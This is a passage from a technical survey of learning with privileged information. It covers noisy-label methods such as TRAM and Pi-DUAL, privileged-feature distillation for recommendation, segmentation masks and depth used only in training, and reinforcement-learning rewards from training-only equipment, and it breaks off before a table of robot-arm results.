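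"Stop" means that training treats the features as fixed in the second term. The ordinary head's errors therefore change only that head, and the feature extractor learns only from the privileged head's errors. After training, engineers discard the privileged head and deploy the rest, which takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network.

The ordinary head approximates the average without using p(z | x), because its cross-entropy is lowest when its output equals the frequency of each label among examples with the same features. On a collection of comments from news sites, z recorded which of 24 attributes, such as a gender or a religion, annotators identified in each comment. The comment largely determines these attributes, so the assumption that z is independent of x fails. Averaging over random values of z classified toxic comments with 97.8% accuracy, the same as a model trained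 without z, while TRAM reached 98.2%.

### Explaining away wrong labels

Collier and colleagues designed TRAM for training data with many wrong labels, where z describes the annotator: an identity number, the time taken to answer, and the number of images already labeled. If one annotator answers at random, an ordinary network can fit those answers only by memorizing individual images, which damages its features. A network that receives the annotator's identity can instead learn to treat this annotator's labels as random. Because z "explains away" the noise in this way, the network's features can develop from the reliable labels.

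In the first demonstration, y was sin(2πx) for 70% of 2,500 training points and a random number between −1 and 1 for the other 30%. The privileged information, z, recorded which points were random. Features learned with z fitted the average curve, 0.7 sin(2πx), almost perfectly, while features learned without z fitted it much worse.

Provodin and colleagues repeated the experiment with zeros in place of z, and TRAM did just as well. The benefit in this experiment came from the network's architecture, which has an extra layer in the privileged head, not from information in z. A plain network reached the same curve when it trained for longer. Provodin and colleagues also dispute the phrase "explain away", because TRAM learned the average curve, flattened by the random values, instead of sin(2πx). This flattening matters less for classification. If 30% of labels are random picks from ten classes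 and the rest are correct, the correct class has an average probability of 0.73 and remains the most likely answer.

The zeros test covers only the artificial curve, and the results on images are more mixed. Collier and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs labeled by online workers, and chose the labels so that about a fifth were wrong. The plain network reached 67.0% accuracy, and TRAM reached 70.1%. Distillation gave 70.2% when the teacher had z and 70.1% when it didn't, so z added almost nothing to distillation. Combining TRAM with distillation gave 71.8%.

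Collier and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which they relabeled with the guesses of 16 trained networks and a simulated annotator that answered at random. TRAM raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.5%, but with a network a quarter of the size, the gain was only 0.3 points. They take this to mean that z helps only networks large enough to memorise wrong labels. Provodin and colleagues suspect instead that the large network had not trained enough and that TRAM's design gave it a head start. But when Collier and colleagues kept the design the same and removed the labeling network's confidence from z, leaving only its identity, the gain also fell to 0.3 points, which suggests that z does contribute.

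### When annotator information works

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested the role of z more directly by changing its content while keeping the methods fixed. They made CIFAR-10H noisier by choosing a wrong label whenever any worker had given one, which left 35.4% of the labels correct. A plain network trained on these labels was 55.0% accurate on correctly labeled test images, and distillation without z reached 47.9%. The table gives the percentage accuracy with four versions of z.

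| Content of z | TRAM | Average over random z | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real information about the annotator | 64.9 | 64.0 | 45.4 |
| Whether the label is correct | 63.3 | 66.7 | 49.9 |
| The label itself | 38.3 | 29.5 | 44.5 |
| Whether it is correct, and the label if it is wrong | 67.8 | 74.4 | 48.2 |

TRAM's design is the same in all four rows, but its accuracy ranges from 38% to 68%, so the content of z matters here. When z is the label, the privileged head can copy it without using the image. Its errors vanish, and the feature extractor learns very little because it learns only from those errors. When z contains the label only for mislabeled examples, the privileged head can copy those labels but must use the image for the rest, so the feature extractor learns mainly from correct labels.

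Nobody could use the last version in practice, because it requires knowing which labels are wrong. For TRAM to help, real annotator information must come close to identifying the wrong labels, and it often does not. On CIFAR-10N, a related set of photographs that records annotators and their answer times only as averages over batches of images, TRAM scored 80.5% and the plain network 80.6%. TRAM's score rose to 87.9% when z indicated which labels were wrong. The labels must also contain enough errors for TRAM to help. On a version of CIFAR-10H with 95.1% correct labels, TRAM scored 85.1% and the plain network 85.8%.

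Enlarging the privileged head improved TRAM, but enlarging the feature extractor beyond a certain size made it worse, because the extractor could then memorise wrong labels from the images alone.

Accuracy also rose when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a unique random code for each training example to z, from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N. The code contains no information about the image or the annotator, but it gives the privileged head an easy way to memorise a wrong label without using the image. Researchers who only compare real z with no z can therefore attribute a gain to annotator information when random codes would also have produced it.

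Longer training removed the benefit on the handwritten digits, but not on these data. The figures above come from networks that stopped training at their best score on held-out data. When training ran to the end, the plain network's accuracy on CIFAR-10H fell from 55.0% to 42.6% and TRAM's fell from 64.9% to 59.2%, so the gap widened.

The strongest evidence that z can help comes from Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*. Their model does not aim at the average over noisy labels. It tries to separate correct labels from wrong ones during training:

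output = [1 − γ(z)] f(x) + γ(z) ε(z).

The prediction network f, the only part used in deployment, takes only the image as input, and the noise network ε takes only z. The gate γ, a number between 0 and 1 computed from z, determines which network has to fit the label. If z suggests that the annotator was careless, the gate can move toward 1 so that the noise network fits the label instead of f.

To control for the effect of the random codes, Wang and colleagues ran the same model with only random codes as z. The table shows accuracy in percent. For ImageNet, 16 trained networks supplied the labels, only 16.2% of which were correct. There, z contained each network's confidence, size and accuracy.

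| Data set | Plain network | Random codes only | Real z and random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51.1 | 53.5 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet, very noisy labels | 47.2 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 83.7 | 84.9 |

On the first two data sets, nearly all of the gain depends on real information about the annotators. On CIFAR-10N, where z is only an average over batches, random codes account for 3.1 of the 4.3 points, and a method for noisy labels that uses no privileged information did better, at 86.6%. Provodin and colleagues, who published a year after Wang and colleagues, did not rerun the image experiments with noisy labels, so the case against TRAM on the artificial curve does not refute these results. The results do, however, apply to data with many wrong labels and a detailed record of who made them.

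### Clicks and dwell times in online shops

Online shops have a large supply of privileged information, because they record what customers do after seeing a recommendation. *Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes its use at the Chinese shopping site Taobao. One model in the paper estimates how likely a customer is to buy an item after clicking on it. Strong clues include how long the customer spends on the item's page and whether they read the reviews or write to the seller, but the site has to rank the items before any click.

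Another model makes a first selection from about 100,000 items within milliseconds. It computes one list of numbers for the customer and one for each item, then scores each item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The item lists are computed in advance, so each request needs only one network run, to compute the customer's list. Facts that depend on both the customer and the item, such as the customer's clicks in the item's category over the past day, would improve the scores but require a new run for every item. Xu and colleagues treat this information as privileged too, because it is available in deployment but using it would take too long.

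Their teacher receives both x and z, whereas the teacher in generalized distillation receives only z. People spend longer on the pages of expensive items but buy them less often, so a teacher given only z could wrongly predict a purchase from a long visit. Given the price as well, it can use the length of the visit to compare interest among expensive items.

Training a teacher first would take too long at this scale, so the teacher and student train together. The student learns without the teacher's outputs during an early warm-up phase, and the teacher is never updated to match the student. In live tests on customers, the method raised clicks by 5.0% in the first selection and purchases by 2.3% in the later ranking. These gains show that the system was worth deploying, but on their own they do not separate the effect of z from the effect of distillation.

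In *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) ran that comparison on three public collections of search results. They used the features most strongly correlated with the label as z and trained students with four kinds of supervision. The score measures how well relevant results rank among the top eight, and 1 is a perfect order.

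| Data set | No teacher | Teacher with x | Teacher with z | Teacher with x and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Istella | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Web30k | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.205 | 0.252 |

A teacher with only x barely helped, so distillation alone does not explain the gains in the last column. A teacher with only z made results worse on two of the three collections, which supports Xu and colleagues' decision to give the teacher both x and z. Yang and colleagues scored each run at its best epoch on the test data, which raises all the scores and may favour methods whose results fluctuate more.

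They also found that as they made z more predictive, the student first improved and then got worse. A teacher that relies heavily on z gives very different answers for similar values of x, and these differences are noise to a student that sees only x.

### Unlabeled examples and the value of z

A linear model shows where a gain in ranking might come from. Let y be a weighted sum of d_x ordinary features, plus a weighted sum of d_z privileged features that are independent of them, plus noise with variance σ². Let V be the variance that the privileged features contribute to y. For n labeled examples, the expected squared error in the ordinary weights is

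without z: d_x(σ² + V)/(n − d_x − 1),

distilled: d_x V/(n − d_x − 1) + d_x σ²/(n − d_x − d_z − 1).

Provodin and colleagues derive both formulas, omitting a small term from the second, and note that the distilled student does slightly worse than the plain model. With ten features of each kind, 121 examples, and σ² and V both equal to 1, the student's error is 0.191 and the plain model's is 0.182. The teacher can separate the effect of z from that of x, but its predictions still include the effect of z, so the student has to average it out over the same 121 examples.

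If we add 890 examples that have x and z but no label, the teacher can label them, and the student averages over 1,011 examples. The first term of its error falls from 0.091 to 0.010, and the total falls to 0.110. Provodin and colleagues conclude that the benefit Yang and colleagues derive for linear models comes largely from the unlabeled data and not from z. But in this model the gain depends on both the unlabeled data and z. Without z, a linear student that imitates a linear teacher with the same inputs copies the teacher's weights, and the error stays at 0.182. Search logs often contain both. Most searches lead to no click, and Yang and colleagues argue for treating these searches as unlabeled instead of counting every result as a failure.

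### Four data sets with plenty of labels

Provodin and colleagues tested four real data sets, all with a label for every training example. These include the shopping data and Korean health records on which distillation gave no gain. The table adds the other two data sets and the results for TRAM. The first two rows use the ranking measure, which runs from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), and the others give accuracy in percent.

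| Data set | Without z | TRAM | Distilled student | Teacher with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers (purchases) | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart Disease | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| NASA-NEO (hazardous asteroids) | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoker or Drinker (Korean health records) | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The teacher does best on every data set, but neither method clearly beats training without z, and TRAM loses 2.5 points on the last data set. These methods are therefore unlikely to help much when a data set is large and fully labeled. But the test did not include the conditions in which other researchers had found gains. The privileged features were clicks, ages, incomes and physical measurements, none of which identify wrong labels, and there were no unlabeled examples for the teacher to label. The students also learned only from the teacher (λ = 1), while those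 of Yang and colleagues learned equally from the teacher and the labels.

Bokov and colleagues report a more recent positive result. In their circle experiment, the gain in accuracy shrank toward zero as they added more noise to z. The model's design and training length stayed the same, so neither can explain the decline.

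## Segmentation masks and depth maps used only in training

Annotators draw a segmentation mask by looking at the image, so the mask, unlike a laboratory test or a shopper's later click, contains little that a good enough model could not work out from the image. It can still help when training examples are few. A depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, contains more new information because a single photograph only partly determines distance.

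### Masks as targets

A segmentation network outputs a probability for every class at every pixel. Training compares these probabilities with the mask using the average cross-entropy,

loss = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i(y_i),

where N is the number of pixels and p_i(y_i) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of pixel i. A road pixel adds 0.22 to the sum if the network gives "road" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gives "road" only 0.1. In deployment, the network needs only the image.

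The share of correct pixels is a poor measure of segmentation quality. If pedestrians cover 1% of an image, a network that never finds a pedestrian can label 99% of the pixels correctly. Researchers therefore usually report intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a network marks 100 pixels as pedestrian, the true region has 120, and 80 pixels are in both. The union has 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 80/140, or about 0.57. A network that never finds a pedestrian has an IoU of 0 for that class. Mean IoU is the average over all classes, and the segmentation scores below are mean IoU in percent.

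Segmentation masks take a long time to draw. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes a widely used collection of street photographs, 5,000 of which have detailed masks. Annotators spent more than 1.5 hours on average drawing and checking each one. They spent less than seven minutes on each of another 20,000 images, which left the object boundaries inaccurate. Newer collections are not necessarily faster to annotate. Annotating the 2,500 driving images in *MUSES* (2024) took 11,827 hours, or 4.7 hours per image.

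### Masks as privileged input to a classifier

Engineers can give an image classifier a segmentation mask as a fourth input channel beside red, green and blue, or use the mask to blank out the background. Both methods change the network's input, so the deployed network would need a mask for every new image. To avoid this, engineers can use the mask only during training, either to guide the network's attention or as an input to a teacher network, which they then distill into a student that receives only the image.

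*VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (Bisla and Choromanska, 2018) compared the first three approaches on magnified photographs of skin lesions. The network had to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from two kinds of harmless growth. Each score in the table is an AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion.

| Use of the mask | AUC for melanoma | Mask needed in deployment |
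|---|---|---|
| None | 0.802 | no |
| Fourth input channel | 0.729 | yes |
| Background blanked out | 0.726 | yes |
| Attention guided ("full focus") | 0.815 | no |
| Attention guided ("half focus") | 0.807 | no |

Guiding attention requires a map of the parts of the image the network relies on. VisualBackProp averages the activations in the deepest layer, enlarges the result to the size of the previous layer, and multiplies it by that layer's average activations. Repeating this layer by layer back to the input gives a map A with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Let m be 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside. Full focus adds the sum of |A − m| to the classification loss, which trains the network to attend to the whole lesion and nothing else. Half focus adds the sum of A(1 − m), which penalises attention outside the lesion but leaves attention inside it unconstrained.

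The test set had 600 images, only 117 of them melanomas, so the sampling error of each AUC is about 0.026 by a standard approximation. Adding the fourth channel and blanking the background each lowered the AUC by nearly three times this error, while both gains from guided attention were smaller than it. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that changing the input hurts performance than that guiding attention improves it.

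Blanking the background removes hairs and rulers that a network can mistake for signs of disease. But it also removes useful evidence, such as the contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin, as Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) note in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*.

Half focus also works with rough masks. Bisla and Choromanska used bounding boxes in place of masks on everyday photographs with 200 kinds of object. Half focus raised average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks the images that contain an object, from 0.260 to 0.287. Full focus, which forces the network to attend to the background in the corners of each box, lowered it to 0.248.

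Blanking out everything outside the relevant area can work if the network also trains on whole images. *Look at here* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used 1,080 X-rays of the collarbone, 322 of them with a fracture or dislocation. Surgeons drew a box around the relevant area in every image, including the normal ones, so that the presence of a box did not reveal the label. Each training batch contained the original X-rays and copies with everything outside the box set to zero. In deployment, the network received whole X-rays. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.986, compared with 0.934 for a method that guides attention.

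### Masks of cell nuclei drawn by a program

In *Synthetic Privileged Information Enhances Medical Image Representation Learning* (2024), Farndale, Walsh and colleagues avoided drawing masks by hand. They used a program called HoVer-Net to find the cell nuclei in 100,000 images of stained bowel tissue, and used copies of the images showing only the nuclei as the privileged information z. These copies contain no measurements beyond the original images, but they pass on what HoVer-Net had learned from nuclei annotated by people.

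The training was self-supervised, so it used no labels. It trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, to give similar lists for two versions of the same image. A small classifier then learned to recognise nine tissue types from these lists. The classifier scored 0.894 when both versions were ordinary images, but 0.778 when each image was paired with a copy showing only its nuclei. This training keeps only the features that both versions share, so the encoder lost information about the tissue between the nuclei.

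A method called TriDeNT adds a third branch, so that training compares two ordinary versions of the image with each other as well as with the nuclei-only copy. The encoder can then keep features that are missing from the copy, and the score rose to 0.928. TriDeNT also raised the score for detecting cancer in lymph nodes, a tissue the encoder had not seen in training, from 0.706 to 0.833.

With another self-supervised loss, TriDeNT again scored highest on bowel tissue, with 0.933 compared to 0.905 without masks. But on lymph nodes it scored only 0.686, while the simple pairing, which had done so badly before, scored 0.888. The masks improved seven of the eight scores in this comparison, but the best way to use them depended on the loss and the tissue.

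### Distilling from a teacher that sees the mask

Rahi and colleagues gave the segmentation mask to a teacher model with two branches. One branch receives the whole image of a skin lesion, and the other receives the image with the background blanked out, so the teacher can use both the isolated lesion and its surroundings. The student receives only the whole image.

The student learns from the labels and from matching the teacher in three ways. It matches the teacher's soft labels, as in generalized distillation, its attention map, and the similarities it finds between image regions. To compute these similarities, each network uses its attention map to produce one list of features for the lesion and another for the surrounding skin. The student matches the teacher's similarities between the lesions in a batch, and between each lesion and its surrounding skin. Because the loss compares these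 similarities rather than the features themselves, the two networks can have different designs and different numbers of features.

The table shows the macro-F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the seven diagnoses. The HAM10000 test images came from the same collection as the training images but showed different lesions. The ISIC 2018 images came from a separate test set without masks.

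| Method | HAM10000 | ISIC 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on images and labels only | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| Lesion region only, from the true mask | 0.669 | – |
| Lesion region only, from a predicted mask | 0.666 | 0.620 |
| Attention guided by the mask | 0.691 | 0.619 |
| Soft labels from an ordinary teacher | 0.714 | 0.671 |
| Soft labels from a teacher with masks | 0.727 | 0.663 |
| Full method | 0.773 | 0.732 |

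Restricting the input to the lesion reduced performance here too, even with a perfect mask. Soft labels from the teacher with masks were about as useful as those from an ordinary teacher, so the masks' benefit did not come through the teacher's predictions alone. On ISIC 2018, the plain student outperformed every method that used masks except the full one.

The full method's gain is hard to explain from its parts, because it appears only when they are all combined. Matching relations without the other comparisons scored 0.679 and 0.661, both below the plain student, and matching attention alone also scored below it. For this reason, and because the paper dates from July 2026, the result needs independent replication. A larger network can also achieve most of the gain without masks. Swin-Tiny, the architecture the teacher is based on, scored 0.754 and 0.730 when trained on images alone. The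 method is therefore most useful where the deployed network must be small, like the student, which has only 0.93 million parameters.

### A segmentation teacher that copies the mask

If the deployed model has to output the mask, a teacher that receives the mask as input can copy it to its output without using the image. Its soft labels then add nothing to the ordinary labels. This trivial-teacher problem resembles the extreme case described by Sharmanska and colleagues, in which z is the label.

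Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Make a Strong Teacher with Label Assistance*, try to avoid the problem by distorting the mask first. Let Y_c be 1 at every pixel of class c and 0 elsewhere. The teacher receives the image and a fourth channel,

φ(Y) = Σ_c w_c Y_c + αZ,

where w_c is a random number for each class, Z is random noise for each pixel, and α sets the strength of the noise. In one training step, all road pixels might have values near −0.4 and all car pixels values near 1.3. In the next step, both numbers are different. The channel still shows which pixels belong together, but the teacher has to look at the image to find out what they are.

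The table shows the results on Cityscapes for STDC2, a fast segmentation network that served as both teacher and student.

| Teacher's fourth channel | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 73.2 |
| Clean mask | 90.0 | 69.4 |
| Random class numbers, no pixel noise | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Random class numbers, weak pixel noise (α = 0.01) | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| Random class numbers, strong pixel noise (α = 1) | 71.7 | 70.5 |

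The best teacher only repeated the labels, and it produced the worst student. Such a teacher should in principle be harmless, but it lowered the student's score by 3.8 points. When the masks were distorted, the teacher scored ten points lower, but its student scored 1.6 points higher than a network trained without a teacher. Too much noise made the mask useless and the teacher worse than an ordinary network.

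Because the numbers are random, the teacher's output for the same image can change from one step to the next, and the student cannot predict these changes. Qiu and colleagues therefore give the teacher two differently distorted versions of each image and penalise the difference between its outputs. Without this penalty, the student scored 73.6 instead of 74.8.

A larger teacher without masks can produce most of the same gain. The score of PSPNet-R18, another small network, rose from 72.6 to 76.2 with a teacher of the same size that saw distorted masks, and to 75.9 with the best of three larger teachers that saw no masks. The main advantage of the distorted masks is therefore that the teacher can be small.

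A teacher that receives the segmentation mask as input can simply copy it to its output. One way to avoid this is to give the teacher other privileged input. In *Learning Using Privileged Information for Segmenting Tumors on Digital Mammograms*, Tzortzis, Makantasis and colleagues (2024) gave the teacher two contrast-enhanced copies of each X-ray image. With a weight of 0.6 on the labels and 0.4 on the teacher, the student had a higher average F1 than the baseline in 15 of 16 settings. With a weight of 0.8 on the labels, it did so in only 8. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

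### Depth as a guide to hard pixels

Depth can separate objects that look alike, such as a chair in front of a table of the same colour. The simplest way to use training-only depth is to have the network predict a depth map as a second output, which may improve the features it shares with segmentation. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Hard Pixel Mining for Depth Privileged Semantic Segmentation*, found that this second task raised the segmentation score on a set of indoor photographs only slightly, from 46.59 to 47.25.

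Their own method also uses depth to decide how much each pixel counts in training, much as SVM+ uses z to identify hard examples. The weight of a pixel is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the network's error in predicting the pixel's depth, since a network that misses a jump in depth often also misses the boundary between two objects. The second is the share of misclassified pixels in the surrounding region. The method finds these regions by dividing the image into 8 by 8 cells and grouping the pixels in each cell by depth. A cushion and a pillow at the same distance fall into one region, and if the network confuses them, all pixels of both get more weight.

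Training adds a second copy of the segmentation loss to the ordinary one, with each pixel's loss multiplied by its weight. A pixel with a depth error of 0.5 in a region where 30% of the pixels are wrong gets a weight of 0.8 in the second copy, so it counts 1.8 times in total instead of once. In deployment, the network receives only the photograph.

With both weights, the score rose from 47.25 to 50.31. Applying them at several scales and starting with the easier pixels raised it to 51.51. Gu and colleagues also tested RDFNet, a related network that receives measured depth in deployment. It scored 49.01, but it trained without the extra weights, so its lower score does not show that measured depth is useless in deployment.

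Some of the gain may come from concentrating on hard pixels rather than from depth. In a test without the easy-first schedule, Gu and colleagues replaced the regions with single pixels, which removes depth from the second number, and the score fell only from 50.93 to 50.04. But the first number still used depth, and the method also beat three earlier methods that find hard pixels without depth.

### Masks and depth from a simulator

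A simulator stores the identity and position of every object it draws, so it can supply masks and depth maps with almost no extra work. Frames from computer games need some manual labeling, but much less than photographs do. *Playing for Data* (2016) extracted 24,966 frames from the game GTA5 and labeled them in 49 hours. That is about seven seconds per image, 771 times faster than the annotation of Cityscapes.

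However, synthetic streets look different from real ones. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to compensate for this difference using real images that have no masks. A common technique is adversarial alignment, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish synthetic from real. The first network trains against the discriminator until it can no longer do so.

*SPIGAN* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2018) aligns the synthetic and real images themselves. A generator network repaints synthetic street scenes, and a discriminator learns to output 1 for real photographs and 0 for repainted scenes. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator's output for repainted scenes approaches 1. The segmentation network trains on the original and repainted scenes, using the simulator's masks for both.

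The generator can fool the discriminator by painting a tree where the simulator had sky, but the simulator's segmentation mask is then wrong for that image. To discourage this, another network is trained to predict the simulator's depth map from the repainted scene. Its errors are added to the generator's loss, which penalizes changes that hide the shape of the scene. Only the segmentation network is used in deployment.

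Lee and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes and on Vistas, a more varied collection of street photographs from around the world. They scored it on seven broad classes.

| Training | Cityscapes | Vistas |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| With repainted images, without depth | 46.0 | 26.8 |
| With repainted images and depth | 53.4 | 44.1 |
| Real images with masks | 65.4 | 70.7 |

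On Vistas, repainting without depth did worse than no adaptation and lowered the score on 80% of images. With depth, scores still fell on 42% of images, but the average improved. Depth helped much less on Cityscapes with 16 classes and higher resolution, where it raised the score from 35.8 to 36.8.

*DADA* (Vu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) aligns the network's outputs instead of the images. The network predicts both classes and depth from the image, and the simulator supplies the targets for synthetic scenes. For each pixel and class, the method computes −p log p from the predicted probability p. This is 0.35 for a probability of 0.5 but 0.01 for 0.99, so the resulting map shows where the network is unsure. The method then divides the map by the predicted depth, which gives nearby objects more influence.

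The discriminator receives the segmentation network's predicted map and learns to output 1 if the map came from a synthetic scene and 0 if it came from a real photograph. The segmentation network is then trained to push the discriminator's output for real photographs toward 1. Its predictions on real streets come to resemble those on synthetic streets, where masks are available for training. Because the discriminator is never given a correct mask, it can make the predictions look similar but cannot check whether they are correct.

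On Cityscapes with 16 classes, the network scored 32.2 without adaptation, 40.8 with alignment but no depth, and 42.6 with the full method. Alignment contributed 8.6 points and depth added 1.8. Adding depth prediction without aligning it gave 40.7, no better than omitting depth, which is consistent with the small gain from a second task in the indoor experiment. Depth also reduced the number of masks needed. With half of the synthetic images, the full method scored 40.9, about the same as alignment without depth did with all of them.

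### Adaptation with large pretrained networks

These scores are mainly of historical interest, because developers now build segmentation networks on vision foundation models, which are large networks that are pretrained on very many images and already cope well with changes in appearance. Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that such models and adaptation work well together. A foundation model with 3.6 times as many parameters improved the score after adaptation by 3.1 points, and the score on kinds of images absent from training by 10.3 points.

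Unsupervised domain adaptation helps less when pretraining and synthetic data are better. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) compares it with training a foundation model only on the labeled source images. Adaptation's advantage fell from 8 points to 2 with better synthetic data, and to zero when the source was a varied set of real images with masks.

Synthetic data can still save a lot of annotation. In the same paper, a model adapted from synthetic images with one sixteenth of the Cityscapes masks scored 85, the same as a model trained with all of them. For the 2,975 images in the Cityscapes training set, this cuts the time spent drawing masks from about 4,500 hours to about 280. The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, so it is unclear whether the 1.8-point gain from DADA would remain with a foundation model.

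Some domain adaptation methods train a network on its own confident predictions for real images, so it learns only from the parts it already predicts confidently. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) addresses this weakness by combining two foundation models. One of them, DINOv3, supplies a typical feature pattern for each class that depends less on whether the image is synthetic or real.

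There is some direct evidence that masks still help as privileged input. Qiu and colleagues used a teacher that was given distorted masks to train segmentation networks based on DINOv2, an earlier foundation model. The score on a standard set of everyday photographs rose from 81.1 to 82.3 with a small version of DINOv2 and from 82.5 to 83.2 with a larger one.

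## Rewards measured by equipment present only in training

A segmentation mask gives a network the correct output for every pixel. Nobody can write down the correct movement of every joint for a robot hand turning a valve, but it is easy to measure how far the valve turned. Reinforcement learning needs only that measurement, which serves as the reward during training, so the robot can later work without the measuring equipment.

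### How a reward changes the policy

A policy π_θ(a | x) gives the probability of each action a when the agent observes x, where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities, the equipment returns a reward R, and the training algorithm makes the policy-gradient update:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π_θ(a | x).

The gradient ∇ log π_θ(a | x) is the change in the parameters that most quickly makes action a more probable. The constant α sets the step size, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. If one reward follows a sequence of actions, the algorithm adds up their gradients and multiplies the sum by R − b.

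Suppose the docking robot brakes with probability 0.30 at some point in its approach, and θ is a single number, the log-odds of braking. The gradient of the log-probability of braking is then 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the robot brakes and earns 2 more than the baseline, a step size of 0.1 raises θ by 0.14 and the probability of braking to 0.33. If it brakes and earns 2 less than the baseline, the probability falls to 0.27.

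The reward only scales the update and is never an input to the policy, so the docking robot can still act without the cameras. The algorithm also never differentiates the reward, so it doesn't need a formula for it, and a person pressing a key can provide the reward instead of a sensor.

These updates raise the reward on average. The expected reward at x is Σ_a π_θ(a | x) R(a), and because ∇π = π ∇ log π, its gradient is the average of R ∇ log π over the actions the policy takes. Each update is a noisy sample of that gradient. Subtracting the baseline b from R leaves the average unchanged, since the probabilities always sum to 1, but a good baseline reduces the noise. The baseline often comes from a critic, which may receive information that the policy lacks.

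When a reward depends on things the policy cannot observe, the updates average over them. If the cameras record skidding on a wet floor but the robot cannot sense the water, updates from wet and dry days push the same parameters in different directions. The policy learns one way of braking for both, just as the classifier in the earlier example gave the same answer for a hundred identical patients.

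### Trackers, door sensors and people

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives three examples of equipment from earlier robot experiments: a motion-capture system that tracked an object's position, a sensor on a door that supplied the reward for opening it, and a second robot that picked up the balls the first one dropped. The door sensor is needed only during training, but the motion-capture system is still needed afterwards if the policy takes the tracked position as an input.

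The second robot returned the objects to their starting positions between attempts, which a person would otherwise have to do. These resets do not measure anything, but they affect what the policy learns because they determine which starting positions it practises from.

People often supply the reward as well. In one experiment in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), a person watched a robot arm and gave each attempt a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts for each task. Larger policies need far more attempts. A training run in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes 5,040. At ten seconds per attempt, judging them would take 14 hours for each run.

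### A robot hand that scores itself

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove the trackers, the reward sensors and the resets all at once. Their robot hand had three fingers with three joints each, and an ordinary colour camera provided its only view of the task. The hand had to turn a valve to a given angle and slide four beads along a rod to given positions.

The reward came from an image classifier instead of measuring equipment. For each task, the researchers spent less than an hour collecting 200 images of the finished result, such as a valve at the right angle. Training then alternated between the policy and the classifier. The classifier learned to tell these goal images from images the robot produced during its attempts, and the policy received the classifier's raw score as its reward.

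Learning from this reward took more samples than learning from a true measurement. In a simulated task where the hand had to reposition a loose object and the policy received the object's exact position, training with resets took about 200,000 samples with the true reward and about 700,000 with the learned one. Without resets, it took 500,000 and 1 million.

Without the resets, the object soon reached the goal and stayed near it during training. The average reward was therefore high, but the policy had practised from very few positions and failed from others. Zhu and colleagues added a second policy, which took turns with the first and received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The second policy kept disturbing the object, so the first had to bring it back from many different positions.

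On the physical hand, an attempt at the valve task succeeded if the valve ended within 15° of the goal. The bead task required all four beads to end within 2 cm of their goals on a 22 cm rod. Policies trained with the disturbances succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while those trained without them failed from most. The success rate on the bead task was above 80%, compared to 10% for random movements. One task took about 5 hours of unattended training and the other about 17 (the paper is inconsistent about which).

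The researchers had no sensor on the valve or the beads during training, so they had to measure the results themselves by saving the policies at intervals and testing them afterwards, setting up each starting position by hand. The goal images showed only one valve and one rod of beads, and a new task needed new images and a new classifier.

### Scoring a robot from video

More recent systems use one reward model for many tasks. The model takes a written instruction and camera images of an attempt, and returns a score. Most of these reward models are vision-language models, which have been trained on large collections of images and text but need further training on videos of robots.

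Such videos mostly show successes, because researchers collected them to teach robots by example. To get failures without filming any, Lee and colleagues paired successful videos with the wrong instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failure for "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was complete. The smaller of their two reward models had an average error of 0.85 on a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), but 1.45 when trained without these artificial failures.

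Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had an average error of 0.67 levels, the lowest of the 22 models they compared on 2,831 videos. An error of that size can hide the difference between nearly finishing a task and finishing it. Lee and colleagues tested the consequences by training a robot arm with three sources of reward. The table shows the success rate over 20 trials.

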